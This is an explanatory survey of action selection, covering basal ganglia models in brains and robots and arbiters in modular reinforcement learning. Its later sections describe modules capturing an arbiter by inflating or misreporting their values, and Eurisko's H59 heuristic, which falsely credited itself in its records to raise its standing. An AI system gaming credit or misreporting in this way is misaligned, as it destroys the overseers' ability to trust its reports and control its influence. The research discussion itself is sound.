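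At high levels of λ, the losing modules interfered with the winner. While the robot followed a wall, part of the command to look for cylinders leaked through and pushed it off course. It lost contact with the wall, the bid for wall-following dropped, and the robot switched to searching. With λ at 0.31 or above, this switch came after 31.7 seconds on average, compared with 45.4 seconds when the experimenters added a filter that completely blocked the losing modules' commands. The filter also reduced needless switching at λ levels of 0.40 and 0.43, where successful robots averaged 21.3 separate bouts of behaviour without it and 9.2 with it, on a task that needs at least seven.

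The right amount of dopamine depended on the strength of the bids. At a dopamine level of 0.15, the robot tended to succeed when it found its first cylinder late, because by then hunger had strengthened the bid for picking it up. It found the cylinder after 67 seconds on average in successful trials and 52 in failed ones. At 0.40 and 0.43, it tended to succeed when it found a cylinder early, after 37 seconds compared with 63 in failed trials, because strong hunger made the interference worse.

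People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine in the striatum, and their movements become slow, small or hard to start. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* notes that some can still move almost normally to escape a fire, and that stripes painted on the floor can help them start walking. In the model, a strong bid likewise partly makes up for the missing dopamine. Doorways make some patients freeze, perhaps because they add a competing bid. But slow movement alone would also fit a system that sets the strength of movements and leaves the choice to other parts of the brain.

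### Competition without a selector

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposes that the brain has no separate selector. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a cup within reach. In his affordance competition hypothesis, the brain prepares several such actions at once, and competition among the neurons that prepare them determines which one happens.

Part of the case for this view is that the brain does not divide neatly into areas for perceiving, deciding and moving. *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”* gives the example of the lateral intraparietal area, which different experiments have linked to control of the gaze, a map of the space around the body and the expected value of options. People also can't always choose before they move. As *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* points out, they often have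 to decide while already moving, as in sport, and circumstances may change before they finish deliberating.

The competition takes place mainly in areas of the parietal and premotor cortex that are connected in both directions. According to *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst*, one advantage is that when the same neurons work out a movement and compete for it, the effort the movement would take can influence the choice directly. A separate selector would need a signal summarising that effort.

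The areas settle on one action through what Cisek calls a distributed consensus. *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game* describes how the area that first commits to an action influences the others until they agree. Prefrontal areas contribute rules and the basal ganglia contribute predictions of reward, so the basal ganglia are one influence among several, and the network as a whole selects the action.

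Saving wiring is a weaker argument for a central switch when the same brain areas control the competing actions. Two possible reaches, for example, can compete within areas that already need connections to guide the arm. But an animal must also choose between reaching and, say, running or grooming. The systems for these are further apart, so a central switch could save more wiring there.

Recordings from monkeys give the hypothesis some support. *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* describes an experiment in which visual cues indicated which target monkeys should choose. Neural activity began to differ between the possible actions about 30 milliseconds later in the globus pallidus than in the cortex. Other studies have found the same order, with the premotor cortex ahead of the striatum. If the basal ganglia made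 the choice, we would expect it to appear there first. But the cues determined the correct action, so there may have been no conflict in the cortex for a selector to resolve.

A more direct test went against the hypothesis. If competition in the parietal cortex decides which hand a person uses, disturbing that area should change the choice. The hand-choice study applied magnetic stimulation to the posterior parietal cortex and found no effect. This is weak evidence against Cisek's view, because the stimulation may have been too mild or other areas may have compensated.

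### Vigour and the details of movement

The basal ganglia may instead control how fast and forcefully an animal acts once other areas have chosen. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, propose that the basal ganglia send the cortex an "urgency signal", which affects both commitment to a choice and the vigour of the movement that follows. An animal can sometimes get more reward per minute by deciding sooner and moving faster, even if it makes more mistakes. Urgency could therefore change which option wins without the basal ganglia comparing the options, because a hurried decision favours whichever option is ahead early on.

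The strongest recent evidence for this kind of view comes from *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026). If SNr output neurons simply held movements back, their activity should fall during a reach. Instead, their overall activity rose and varied with the details of the movement. Ruan and Yin then altered this activity for 12.5 milliseconds at a time. A pause could abort a movement, whereas it should release one if the SNr is a simple gate. A burst made the limb move faster and changed its path, but left the sequence of movements the same.

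Extra firing does not by itself rule out a selector. In the 2006 robot, output on the losing channels rose to 182 per cent of its baseline whenever the model cleanly selected a winner. In monkeys, Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, found that SNr neurons fired less to allow an action and more to suppress one. They also showed that excitatory inputs to part of the SNr help cause this suppression, much as the diffuse excitation in the model does. So it matters whether the neurons that fire more during a reach are suppressing other actions or shaping the reach itself. Ruan and Yin's burst altered the reach, which suggests that they are shaping it.

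*Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements* (Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber, 2025) reports that individual SNr neurons in mice paused their firing for specific forelimb movements, and that together they covered the whole task. This role is somewhere between a gate and a fine control. University of Basel's *A switchboard with precision* describes the signals as far more detailed than a general "go" or "stop". They could still be selecting, but among small pieces of movement rather than whole activities such as feeding.

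Humphries, one of the builders of the 2006 robot, now thinks the on-off account is too limited. On one side of the brain, a rat has about 2.8 million neurons in the striatum and only about 30,000 in the output regions. Humphries estimates that the mouse SNr, an output region, projects to regions with 13 to 154 times as many neurons as it has. If each output neuron could only be on or off, the output could carry just a few thousand bits. Humphries proposes that each neuron instead controls the strength of a pattern of inhibition spread over many targets, and that these patterns add up.

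This bottleneck is a bigger problem for detailed control than for selection. Picking one of a thousand actions takes only about ten bits, while steering a limb takes a continuous stream of information. Other circuits also seem able to handle some of the details. Redgrave and colleagues' drugged rats, which bit at whatever touched their whiskers, could coordinate the head and mouth well enough to bite a moving object even though the basal ganglia sent no changing signals.

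Other results are hard to explain with a theory that deals only with vigour. Arcizet and Krauzlis, in *Covert spatial selection in primate basal ganglia*, recorded from the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, while animals attended to one location without making any visible movement. The neurons were still strongly selective for the relevant location. Lintz and Felsen (2016), in *Basal ganglia output reflects internally-specified movements*, found that SNr activity before a movement differed depending on whether the mice chose the movement themselves or a stimulus dictated it, although both kinds earned the same reward.

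The circuit is also more complicated than in the 2001 model, which gives the external globus pallidus only a regulating role. In *Excitatory drive to the globus pallidus external segment facilitates action initiation* (2025), Yoshida and Hikosaka report that in monkeys it also helps start actions. *The External Globus Pallidus is a Basal Ganglia Output Hub* describes separate groups of neurons there for walking and for skilled forelimb movements. Stimulating the striatal neurons that make release harder in the model could even make an animal walk. A Harvard study reported in Neuroscience News' *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills* found that the basal ganglia use different patterns of activity for learned and natural movements. Whether the brain has a central selector may therefore depend on the kind of action.

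### Telling the views apart

The three views make different predictions about experiments that researchers can already do.

| Observation | Central selector | Distributed consensus | Vigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the winner first becomes clear | Basal ganglia | Whichever cortical area commits first | Outside the basal ganglia |
| Effect of briefly changing basal ganglia output when two options are closely matched | A different choice | At most a small bias | The same choice, carried out faster or slower |
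| Effect of disturbing the sensorimotor cortex at that moment | Changed bids, still compared in the basal ganglia | A different choice | Depends on where the choice is made |
| Neurons that fire more during a movement | Those restraining rejected actions | No clear prediction | Those shaping the movement itself |

Ruan and Yin's experiment comes closest to the second test, but they disturbed a skilled reach rather than a choice between two options. A more informative experiment would give the same 12.5-millisecond burst to a mouse choosing between food and water at equally close spouts. If the burst reliably changed which spout the mouse went to, a pure vigour account would be hard to defend. If it changed only the mouse's speed, even when hunger and thirst were evenly balanced, the case for a central selector would be much weaker.

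So far, the evidence against a simple on-off gate is strong, but the evidence against the basal ganglia helping to choose is weaker. The cortex may choose between two reaches, while the basal ganglia choose between reaching and running away.

### Where each arrangement could fail

If the basal ganglia are a central selector, they could disrupt every action even if they haven't stopped working. Although every module in the robot still worked, the robot failed when all its bids were too high and when the single parameter representing dopamine was too low or too high.

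There may also be a route around the selector. *Motor cortex directly excites the substantia nigra pars reticulata* (Thompson, Wekwejt and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in two motor areas of the mouse cortex connect directly to SNr neurons and can make them fire much faster. Because this route skips the competition in the striatum, the motor cortex might be able to strengthen the restraint on some actions without winning that competition. Whether this counts as a bypass depends on whether the striatum can override it. The 2001 model does not address this because it has no such connection.

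If brain areas chose actions by distributed consensus, no single fault would stop every action. But an area that received its evidence early, or needed less of it, could commit first and sway the others too often, even if its signals were no stronger. Two areas that committed to different actions at the same time might block each other. Bypass would also be hard to define, because no part of the brain would have the function of blocking commands.

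If the basal ganglia set vigour, the brain can choose correctly and still fail to act on the choice. The robot with too little dopamine often chose to pick up a cylinder but stopped before raising its arm. With too much urgency, an animal would repeatedly commit to whatever looked best at first glance. Modules whose evidence arrives quickly would then win too often, and an observer who counted only the wins might conclude that their bids were inflated.

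## Can a module take control by reporting larger values?

A module can take control by reporting larger values if the arbiter compares those values directly. This can happen unintentionally, because a module's Q-values are in the units of its own reward. If one programmer writes a reward of 10 where another would have written 1, the module's bids become ten times as large.

### Bidding the expected loss

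The animal between the bush and the stream did best when the module with more to lose went first. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, turned this idea into a learning rule. Besides its Q-values, each module keeps a number W for each state, which is its bid. The arbiter carries out the action of the module with the highest W. Every other module then updates its own bid:

W ← (1 − α)W + α × (Q − (r + γV))

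Q is the module's estimate of the value it would have received if the arbiter had chosen its action. The reward it received after the other module's action is r, V is its best Q-value in the state that followed, and γ is the discount factor. The expression in the outer brackets is therefore the value the module lost because the arbiter chose the other module's action. The learning rate α is 1 for the first update, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so W is the average of the losses so far.

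A module needs no information about its rivals to do this. If another module's action suits it as well as its own, its loss is zero, so its bid falls towards zero and it stops competing for that state.

Humphrys compares this rule with bidding raw Q-values, using two modules and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the modules bid their raw Q-values, module 1 bids 1.1 for action 1 and module 2 bids 0.9 for action 2. Module 1 wins, and the modules collect a total of 1.1. Under W-learning, module 1 bids only 0.1, because that is all it would lose if the arbiter chose action 2. Module 2 wins with its bid of 0.9, and the total rises to 1.9.

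If module 1's rewards are multiplied by ten, its values for the actions become 11 and 10. Its bid rises to 1, which beats 0.9, and the arbiter switches to action 1. In the original units, the total falls from 1.9 back to 1.1. Any factor above nine has the same effect.

Module 1 still ranks the actions in the same order, and it would behave exactly as before if it controlled the body alone. Humphrys proves that multiplying all of a module's rewards by a positive constant multiplies its bids by the same constant and leaves its own policy unchanged. An engineer who tested each module separately would therefore find nothing wrong.

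Humphrys deliberately made the bids depend on the scale of the rewards. A designer may want a strong predator-avoiding module, with a reward of −10 for seeing a predator, or a weak one, with a reward of −0.1. The size of the reward is the only way to express that predators matter more than dirt. But a large reward has the same effect in W-learning whether the goal is important or whoever set the reward preferred big numbers.

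### When the leader's bid goes unchecked

Only the losing modules update their bids. When a module's chosen action is carried out, its expected loss is zero, so updating its bid would pull the bid down to zero. Another module would then outbid it, and the contest would never settle.

The drawback is that nothing corrects a leader's bid that is too high. If it starts at an unfairly high value by accident, Humphrys notes, "it will never be challenged". Suppose module 1 in the original table starts with a bid of 5. Module 2's bid climbs to 0.9 and stops there, so the arbiter always chooses action 1, and module 1 has captured it because of a bad starting value. Humphrys prevents this by starting every bid at zero or at a random negative value.

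Even then, the winner can depend on which module acts first. Humphrys gives an example with three modules, in which the losses are as follows:

| Module in control | Loss to module 1 | Loss to module 2 | Loss to module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 3 | – | 0 |
| Module 3 | 0 | 9 | – |

If module 2 acts first, module 1 learns a bid of 3, takes over, and stays in control because the other modules lose nothing when it acts. If module 3 acts first, module 2 learns a bid of 9 and takes over, and module 1's bid then rises only to 3. Module 2 stays in control because it keeps the bid it learned against module 3. Module 1 loses 3 every time, even though no module would lose anything if module 1 were in control. This is also capture, although every bid started at zero and came from an actual loss.

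### The house robot

Humphrys tested these rules on a simulated house robot. It had to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, stay out of the family's way and return to a plug to recharge. It scored 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, and lost points for things like getting in the family's way or leaving a fire burning.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single learner trained on the overall score | 6.285 |
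| Hand-written hierarchy: fire, then people, then dirt | 8.612 |
| W-learning | 13.446 |
| Learned switch between modules | 13.641 |
| W-learning with bids based on everything the robot senses | 14.871 |
| Raw Q-value bids | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

In negotiated W-learning, each module calculates its loss directly instead of learning it from experience. It subtracts its Q-value for the leader's action from its Q-value for its own preferred action, and bids the difference. The highest bidder becomes the new leader if it beats the old leader's bid, and the process repeats until no module outbids the leader. This took 2.3 rounds on average.

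Raw Q-value bidding beat ordinary W-learning, which is surprising given the two-action table. Humphrys attributes this to the house containing few conflicts like the one in the table. When two modules gave their highest values to moves in nearly the same direction, neither lost much if the other's move was chosen. If module 2 had valued action 1 at 0.8 instead of 0, both actions would have had the same total value, 1.9.

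Ordinary W-learning was also handicapped because each module based its bid only on what it sensed. The fire module, for example, made the same bid for a given direction of smoke whether the dirt module was about to go the same way or the opposite way.

Humphrys chose the size of each module's reward with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates, and judged each combination by the robot's overall score. The modules never received that score, but it still shaped their bids through the reward sizes. The results therefore show how well the bidding rules work once the reward sizes are tuned, but not how badly the robot would do without tuning.

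The best scale also depended on the arbiter. The charging module's reward was 0.01 in the best W-learning robot and 0.41 in the best robot with raw Q-value bids. Some of that difference may be chance, since many combinations might score about equally well. But the difference suggests that a designer can't set a module's strength once and reuse the module anywhere.

The learned switch needed no such tuning. It received only each module's suggested action and learned from the overall score which module to choose. The comparison with the bidding methods is uneven, though, because the switch chose among five modules and the bidding robots had eight.

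### Adding up the modules' values

An arbiter can also add up the modules' Q-values for each action and take the action with the highest total, as DAMN did with steering votes. When two modules disagree over two actions, the sum always favours the module that would lose more Q-value if overruled. W-learning does the same, so summing is equally sensitive to the scale of the modules' values.

Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, works through a case with a bunny that has a wolf immediately to its right and food beyond the wolf. The FindFood module gets 1 for reaching food and −0.1 for every other step. The AvoidWolf module gets −1 for meeting the wolf and, in this example, 0.5 for every safe step. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with a small slip in one of Simpkins's figures corrected, the values are:

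| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.40 | **1.57** |
| Total with FindFood's rewards multiplied by ten | **7.60** | 7.15 |

With the original rewards, the bunny moves left and survives. Multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten makes it walk into the wolf and die, as would any factor above 7.5.

In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten in an experiment with the bunny on a five-by-five grid. The bunny scored 1 for a step on which it found food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. With an arbiter that added up Q-values, its score settled clearly below the level it had reached with matched rewards. Excessive caution is a milder failure than walking into the wolf, because a bunny that only avoids the wolf never eats but still scores 0.5 per step.

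Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to reuse each other's modules. They point out that in earlier work on modular learning, one team had always written all the modules and so had given them comparable rewards. A programmer who borrowed an AvoidWolf module would have to rewrite its rewards to match the rest of the agent.

A module's values can be too large even when all modules use the same scale. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the reward a module will collect if it chooses every later action itself, but in a shared body other modules will often choose instead. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this an "illusion of control". For example, a feeding module might bid high for the first step towards a distant bush, although the escape module will turn the animal back before it gets there.

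One remedy is Sarsa, a learning method that estimates the value of the actions the agent goes on to take, including those other modules choose. Simpkins and Isbell's summing arbiter used it for this reason. The illusion can also stall an agent that sums Q-values, as a later section explains.

### An arbiter that ignores the values

Simpkins and Isbell's solution, Arbi-Q, is an arbiter that learns by reinforcement which module to choose, without receiving the modules' Q-values. In each state it picks a module, carries out that module's preferred action, and learns from a separate reward how well the choice turned out. In Simpkins's example, it learns that when the agent is next to the wolf, putting FindFood in charge is worth 0.5 and putting AvoidWolf in charge is worth 0.95. These values stay the same if either module's rewards are multiplied by ten.

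In the grid experiment, Arbi-Q did as well when AvoidWolf's rewards were multiplied by ten as when they were unchanged. Its scores were similar to those of the summing arbiter with matched rewards.

But someone has to write the arbiter's reward. Simpkins and Isbell used 1 for food, 0 for the wolf and 0.5 otherwise, the same score they used to judge the bunny. The summing arbiter had no access to that score. The experiment shows that an arbiter trained on the right measure doesn't need comparable bids, but finding the right measure may be hard. Humphrys accidentally wrote an overall reward for the house robot under which the best strategy was to jump in and out of the charging plug constantly. An arbiter trained on that reward would give the charging module far too much control, even if its bids were small.

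Gupta and colleagues compared several arbiters on a racetrack, a version of the bunny's world and the Atari game Q*bert. Adding up Q-values gave poor results when the modules' scales didn't match. Differences in scale didn't affect Arbi-Q, but it learned slowly and settled on worse strategies. They attribute this to its giving one module complete control. In their version of the bunny's world, a predator follows the bunny almost all the time. The bunny ignores the predator when the food module is in charge and ignores the food when the predator module is in charge.

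Their alternative, GRACIAS, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state. It multiplies each module's Q-values by its weight, adds the results and takes the action with the highest total. Like Arbi-Q, it learns from the agent's overall reward. It worked despite mismatched scales in all three games and learned better strategies than Arbi-Q. Later, *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) described both a selector that picks a single module and one that weights them all.

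Weighting brings back some of the risk, because GRACIAS still uses the modules' Q-values. It learns weights that suit the scales of those values during training. If one module's values later became ten times larger, that module would dominate until the arbiter learned new weights. Arbi-Q would not be affected, but it favours modules that have produced good results, which gives a module another way to gain control (see the next section).

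### The impossibility result

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that no arbiter of this kind can be ideal. They treated modules as voters and applied a version of Arrow's theorem, the economist Kenneth Arrow's result about combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Simpkins and Isbell list five properties that an arbiter should have:

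- **Universality:** it can handle any set of modules, whatever their preferences.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers action A, it chooses A.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** its choice between A and B depends only on how the modules compare A and B, and a third action C makes no difference.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one module's Q-values does not change its choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module gets its way all the time.

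According to the theorem, no arbiter has all five when there are three or more actions. With two actions, a majority vote works except when there is a tie. With three, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the feeding module ranks eating first, then drinking, then hiding. The drinking module ranks drinking first, then hiding, then eating, and the escape module ranks hiding first, then eating, then drinking. Two of the three modules prefer eating to drinking, two prefer drinking to hiding, and two prefer hiding to eating. Whichever action the arbiter picks, a majority of the modules prefer another one.

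Arbiters that add up Q-values violate scale invariance, and a fixed ranking violates non-dictatorship if the top module always has a preference. Bhat and colleagues recommended a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides for the good of the whole agent, and Simpkins and Isbell present Arbi-Q as one. But the theorem covers arbiters that use only the modules' preferences. Arbi-Q also has its own reward, so it is arguably outside the theorem.

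### How far the result reaches

The five properties, as worded, are not quite enough to make an ideal arbiter impossible. Humphrys describes a rule, adapted from work by John Grefenstette, that multiplies the modules' Q-values for each action instead of adding them:

| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Module 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | **0.72** | 0.36 |
| Product with module 1's values multiplied by ten | **7.2** | 3.6 |
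| Product with 5 added to module 1's values | 4.72 | **4.86** |

Multiplying module 1's values by ten multiplies both products by ten, so the same action wins. If all values are positive, this rule has every property on the list. In *Social Welfare Orderings for Ratio-Scale Measurable Utilities*, the economists Tsui and Weymark (1997) study rules for combining values whose unit is arbitrary but whose zero is fixed. Weighted products are the standard example.

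The product rule fails when a module's zero point moves, as in the last row. This can easily happen when modules are written separately. If a programmer adds 0.5 to a module's reward on every step and the discount factor is 0.9, all its Q-values rise by 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The module's own behaviour stays the same, because all actions gain equally. So the impossibility holds only if "scale invariance" covers changes of zero as well as unit.

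Negative values cause a worse problem. In another of Humphrys's examples, four modules all value one action at 0.1 and another at −0.2. The product of four negative numbers is positive, so the products are 0.0001 and 0.0016, and the rule selects the action that every module values less. Adding a constant to make all the values positive solves this, but the size of the constant can then determine the winner.

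The rules are therefore sensitive to different changes in a single module's rewards:

| Rule | Multiplying the rewards | Adding a constant to the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw Q-value | Can change the winner | Can change the winner |
| W-learning, or adding Q-values | Can change the winner | No effect |
| Multiplying positive Q-values | No effect | Can change the winner |
| Arbi-Q | No effect | No effect |

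An arbiter without its own reward can also remove both effects by converting each module's values to a range from 0 for its worst action to 1 for its best. But this violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding an action that no module would choose can change which of the other actions wins. With this conversion, each module in Humphrys's first table scores its favourite action 1 and the other 0, so the two actions tie. If a third action worth 0 to both modules is added, action 2 wins by 1.91 to 1, because module 1 now scores it almost as high as action 1. If the third action is instead worth 1.05 to module 1 and −9 to module 2, action 1 wins by 1.91 to 1.

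Humphrys had a different objection, that converting the values makes every module equally strong, so the designer can no longer make fire count for more than dirt.

### Misreporting on purpose

When an agent chooses by adding up its modules' Q-values, a module can win by reporting ten times its true values. This rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the comparison between actions A and B uses only the totals for A and B. Simpkins and Isbell are therefore wrong to say that independence stops a module from influencing the choice by misreporting its preferences.

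The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, concerns misreporting. It applies to any voting rule that does not rely on chance, allows voters to have any preferences and lets at least three options win. Under such a rule, unless one voter is a dictator, a voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences.

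Converting every module's values to a range from 0 to 1, for example, prevents a module from taking control by multiplying its values by ten. But a module can still get its way by misreporting how much it values one action relative to another. Suppose there is a third action, worth 0 to module 1 and −0.1 to module 2. With accurate reports, action 2 beats action 1 by 1.91 to 1.1. If module 1 falsely reports that action 2 is worth 0 to it, the total for action 2 drops to 1, and module 1 gets action 1.

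Most of the modules in this section can't choose to exaggerate their bids. A module in W-learning calculates its bid with a fixed formula, and Humphrys sees little scope for game theory among such modules. Their bids become too large through a designer's choice of units, a fault or a bad starting value. Training could also inflate them if it judged each module by its time in control, because it would then favour larger and larger rewards. The genetic algorithm in the house-robot test instead judged whole robots by their overall score, so a module that won too often made its robot less likely to survive.

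Charging modules for control is one possible defence. Humphrys describes a 1996 system by Eric Baum in which small rules bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, then collects the reward for its action and a payment from the next winner. A rule that bids more than it earns eventually goes bankrupt, and the system deletes it. But Baum's rules all served one goal and earned the same kind of reward. If modules had separate goals, each could inflate a payment in its own units as easily as a bid, so the money would have to come from outside the modules. Humphrys adds that only the winner earns anything in Baum's system, so the other rules gain nothing from a compromise.

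### A coordinator that knows less than its parts

*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (2008), by the economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, models a coordinator in the brain that can't check what a module reports. The coordinating system takes the future into account and sets the rules. A second system values only the present, but it alone has information about how much consumption is worth right now. If the first system relied on the second's reports, the second would always report a strong need. Brocas and Carrillo show that the best response is to link consumption to effort, so that a person who wants to consume more today has to work more today.

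The same idea would work for the imaginary animal. Suppose a long meal is worth 6 more than a short one to the feeding module when reserves are low, and 2 more when they are not. The coordinator should allow a long meal only when reserves are low, but it can't measure them. It offers the module a short meal at the surface or a long one that requires digging. Digging reduces the long meal's value to the module by 4. The module gains 2 by choosing the long meal when reserves are low and would lose 2 by choosing it when they are not, so its choice shows whether reserves are low.

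This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that a voter might have any preferences. Here the coordinator already has information that the module prefers not to dig and about how much a meal could be worth to it. Getting reliable information about the reserves still takes effort, because the animal has to dig whenever it is hungry. A coordinator that could measure the reserves itself would let it eat at the surface. Digging must also lower the feeding module's own reward. If it only tires the legs, the module will choose the long meal every time.

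## Can a module take control by earning the arbiter's trust?

An arbiter can learn from experience which module to follow. Its trust in a module is a stored score based on past results, and modules that score well get more control. Arbi-Q works this way, and multiplying a module's rewards by ten has no effect on it. But a module can still capture such an arbiter if its score rises for reasons other than its usefulness to the agent.

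### A rule that credited itself

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford University to make discoveries. Its modules were rules of thumb, which Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, calls heuristics. They could propose an experiment, a new concept or another heuristic. Each had a Worth between 0 and 1,000. When several heuristics applied to one task, Eurisko preferred those with higher Worth, other things being equal.

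Worth was a good guide when simulations tested it. Lenat had Eurisko design fleets for a war game in which players build spaceships on a fixed budget. The Worth of energy guns started at 500, and Eurisko lowered it to 100 after many simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to these guns. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

Eurisko also removed a heuristic that came up for consideration too often. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might apply to a task and a more careful test for whether it did. Eurisko copied one heuristic and loosened the copy's quick test, so that meeting any one of the conditions was enough. The copy passed the quick test far more often than the original, but passed the careful test no more often. Eurisko detected this from its records and deleted the copy.

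The records did not help with a heuristic named H59, which altered them. H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat had to monitor it closely to find out why. Whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic wrote its name into the "creator" entries of the most valuable new concepts and did nothing useful.

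This was hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not modify.

H59 is close to the line between capture and bypass. It tampered with the arbiter's inputs, but only when Eurisko ran it. Refusing to run it would have prevented the false credit, so by that test it was capture. This didn't require a motive, because Eurisko kept producing new heuristics and favoured those with high Worth, so a heuristic that happened to raise its own Worth was likely to survive.

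### Free riding

A module can also get undeserved credit without touching the records. In the 1970s and 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland developed classifier systems, in which many simple rules compete to act. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it whenever its conditions hold. A winning rule transfers its bid to the rules that acted just before it and made its action possible. Over many rounds, credit for a reward passes back along the chain of rules that led to it.

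Several rules can be active at once, which allows free riding. Suppose one rule presses a lever that delivers a reward of 10, and a second rule has no effect but is always active at the same time. If they share the reward equally, each gets 5. If each also bids a tenth of its strength, both strengths settle at 50, where the bid equals the payment. Without the free rider, the useful rule would have settled at 100, so it may now lose contests that it should win.

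Eric Baum blamed such problems on a lack of property rights. In his system, rules pay for control, and only one rule at a time owns the right to act, so no other rule can share its reward. Suppose the right to act is worth 5 when the animal is far from the lever and 8 when the animal is next to it. A rule that walks the animal to the lever buys at 5 and sells at 8. A rule that does nothing while the animal is next to the lever buys at 8 and sells for at most 8. It makes no profit, so even a small charge for computing time would bankrupt it.

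H59's method would fail here too, because rules cannot alter the accounts. But the price of the right to act depends on what other rules will pay, so a rule that makes the situation look more promising than it is can sell that right at a profit until the rules that overpay go bankrupt.

### Habit and planning

The brain may also give control to modules according to their reliability. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) considers two modules that pursue the same rewards. A planning module, which the paper associates with the prefrontal cortex, works out step by step what each action will lead to. A habit module, which it associates with the dorsolateral striatum, stores a single learned value for each action in each situation, with no record of which reward that value came from.

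Experiments on rats can distinguish planning from habit. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever and collect a food pellet from a tray. They then make the pellets less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Next they test whether the rat still presses the lever, without delivering any pellets, so that it can't learn anything new about the result. After moderate training, the rat presses less for pellets it no longer wants, which suggests planning, but after extensive training it keeps pressing, which suggests habit.

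Damage to the dorsolateral striatum prevents this change, so even heavily trained rats respond to the loss of value. Damage to certain prefrontal areas makes rats insensitive to that loss even after only moderate training. Each module can therefore control lever pressing without the other. The remaining question is how the brain chooses between them when both work but disagree.

Daw and colleagues propose that the arbiter uses whichever module's estimate is less uncertain. Suppose the habit module's estimate of the value of pressing the lever is 0.9, with a variance of 0.01, and the planning module's estimate is 0.2, with a variance of 0.03. The arbiter then uses 0.9. If the variances were swapped, it would use 0.2. Unlike the arbiters that compare Q-values, this one does not favor the module with the larger estimate.

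In simulations by Daw and colleagues, planning's estimates were more certain early in training, because planning applied each new experience to the whole task at once, while the habit module passed the information back gradually. With more training, the habit module's estimate for the lever became the more certain one, because planning needed an extra step of calculation to value the lever press, and each step added error. Planning kept control of collecting food from the tray, the action closest to the food. It also kept control of the lever when two actions led to two different foods, because the animal then had less experience of each. Rats show the same pattern, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence about the tray less persuasive.

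The rat that presses for pellets it no longer wants shows a weakness of trust based on past accuracy. The habit module's stored value is now wrong, but its variance stays low until the rat presses the lever and experiences the new result. Whether the module has captured the arbiter depends on how often foods lose their value. If they rarely do, the module's accuracy may justify its control over the lever. But if the change is common and the arbiter keeps relying on old successes, the habit module will control the lever more often than it should.

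In Daw and colleagues' model, each module computes its own variance by sound statistical methods. A module that underestimated its variance would win too often, even if it reported modest values.

### Looking for the arbiter in people

In 2014, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty used brain scans to look for an arbiter of this kind. Fully calculating each module's uncertainty would take so much effort that habit would no longer save any, so their model estimates reliability from recent surprises. Trust in planning falls when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and trust in habit falls when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. They found that activity in the lower outer part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both modules.

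Lee and O'Doherty repeated and extended this test with Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*. Twenty-four adults took part, 22 of them in a scanner. In each trial, a participant made two choices in a row to win a silver, red or blue token, and each token's cash value changed from trial to trial. In some blocks a choice led to its more likely destination 90 per cent of the time, while in others two destinations were equally likely, which made planning unreliable. The second choice offered either two options or four.

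Participants relied less on planning when the destinations were unpredictable. They relied on it more when there were four options, although Kim and colleagues had expected the extra effort to make people rely more on habit. When the task was both unpredictable and complex, participants favoured habit. How much they relied on each was estimated from a model of their choices, the best-fitting of 117 versions.

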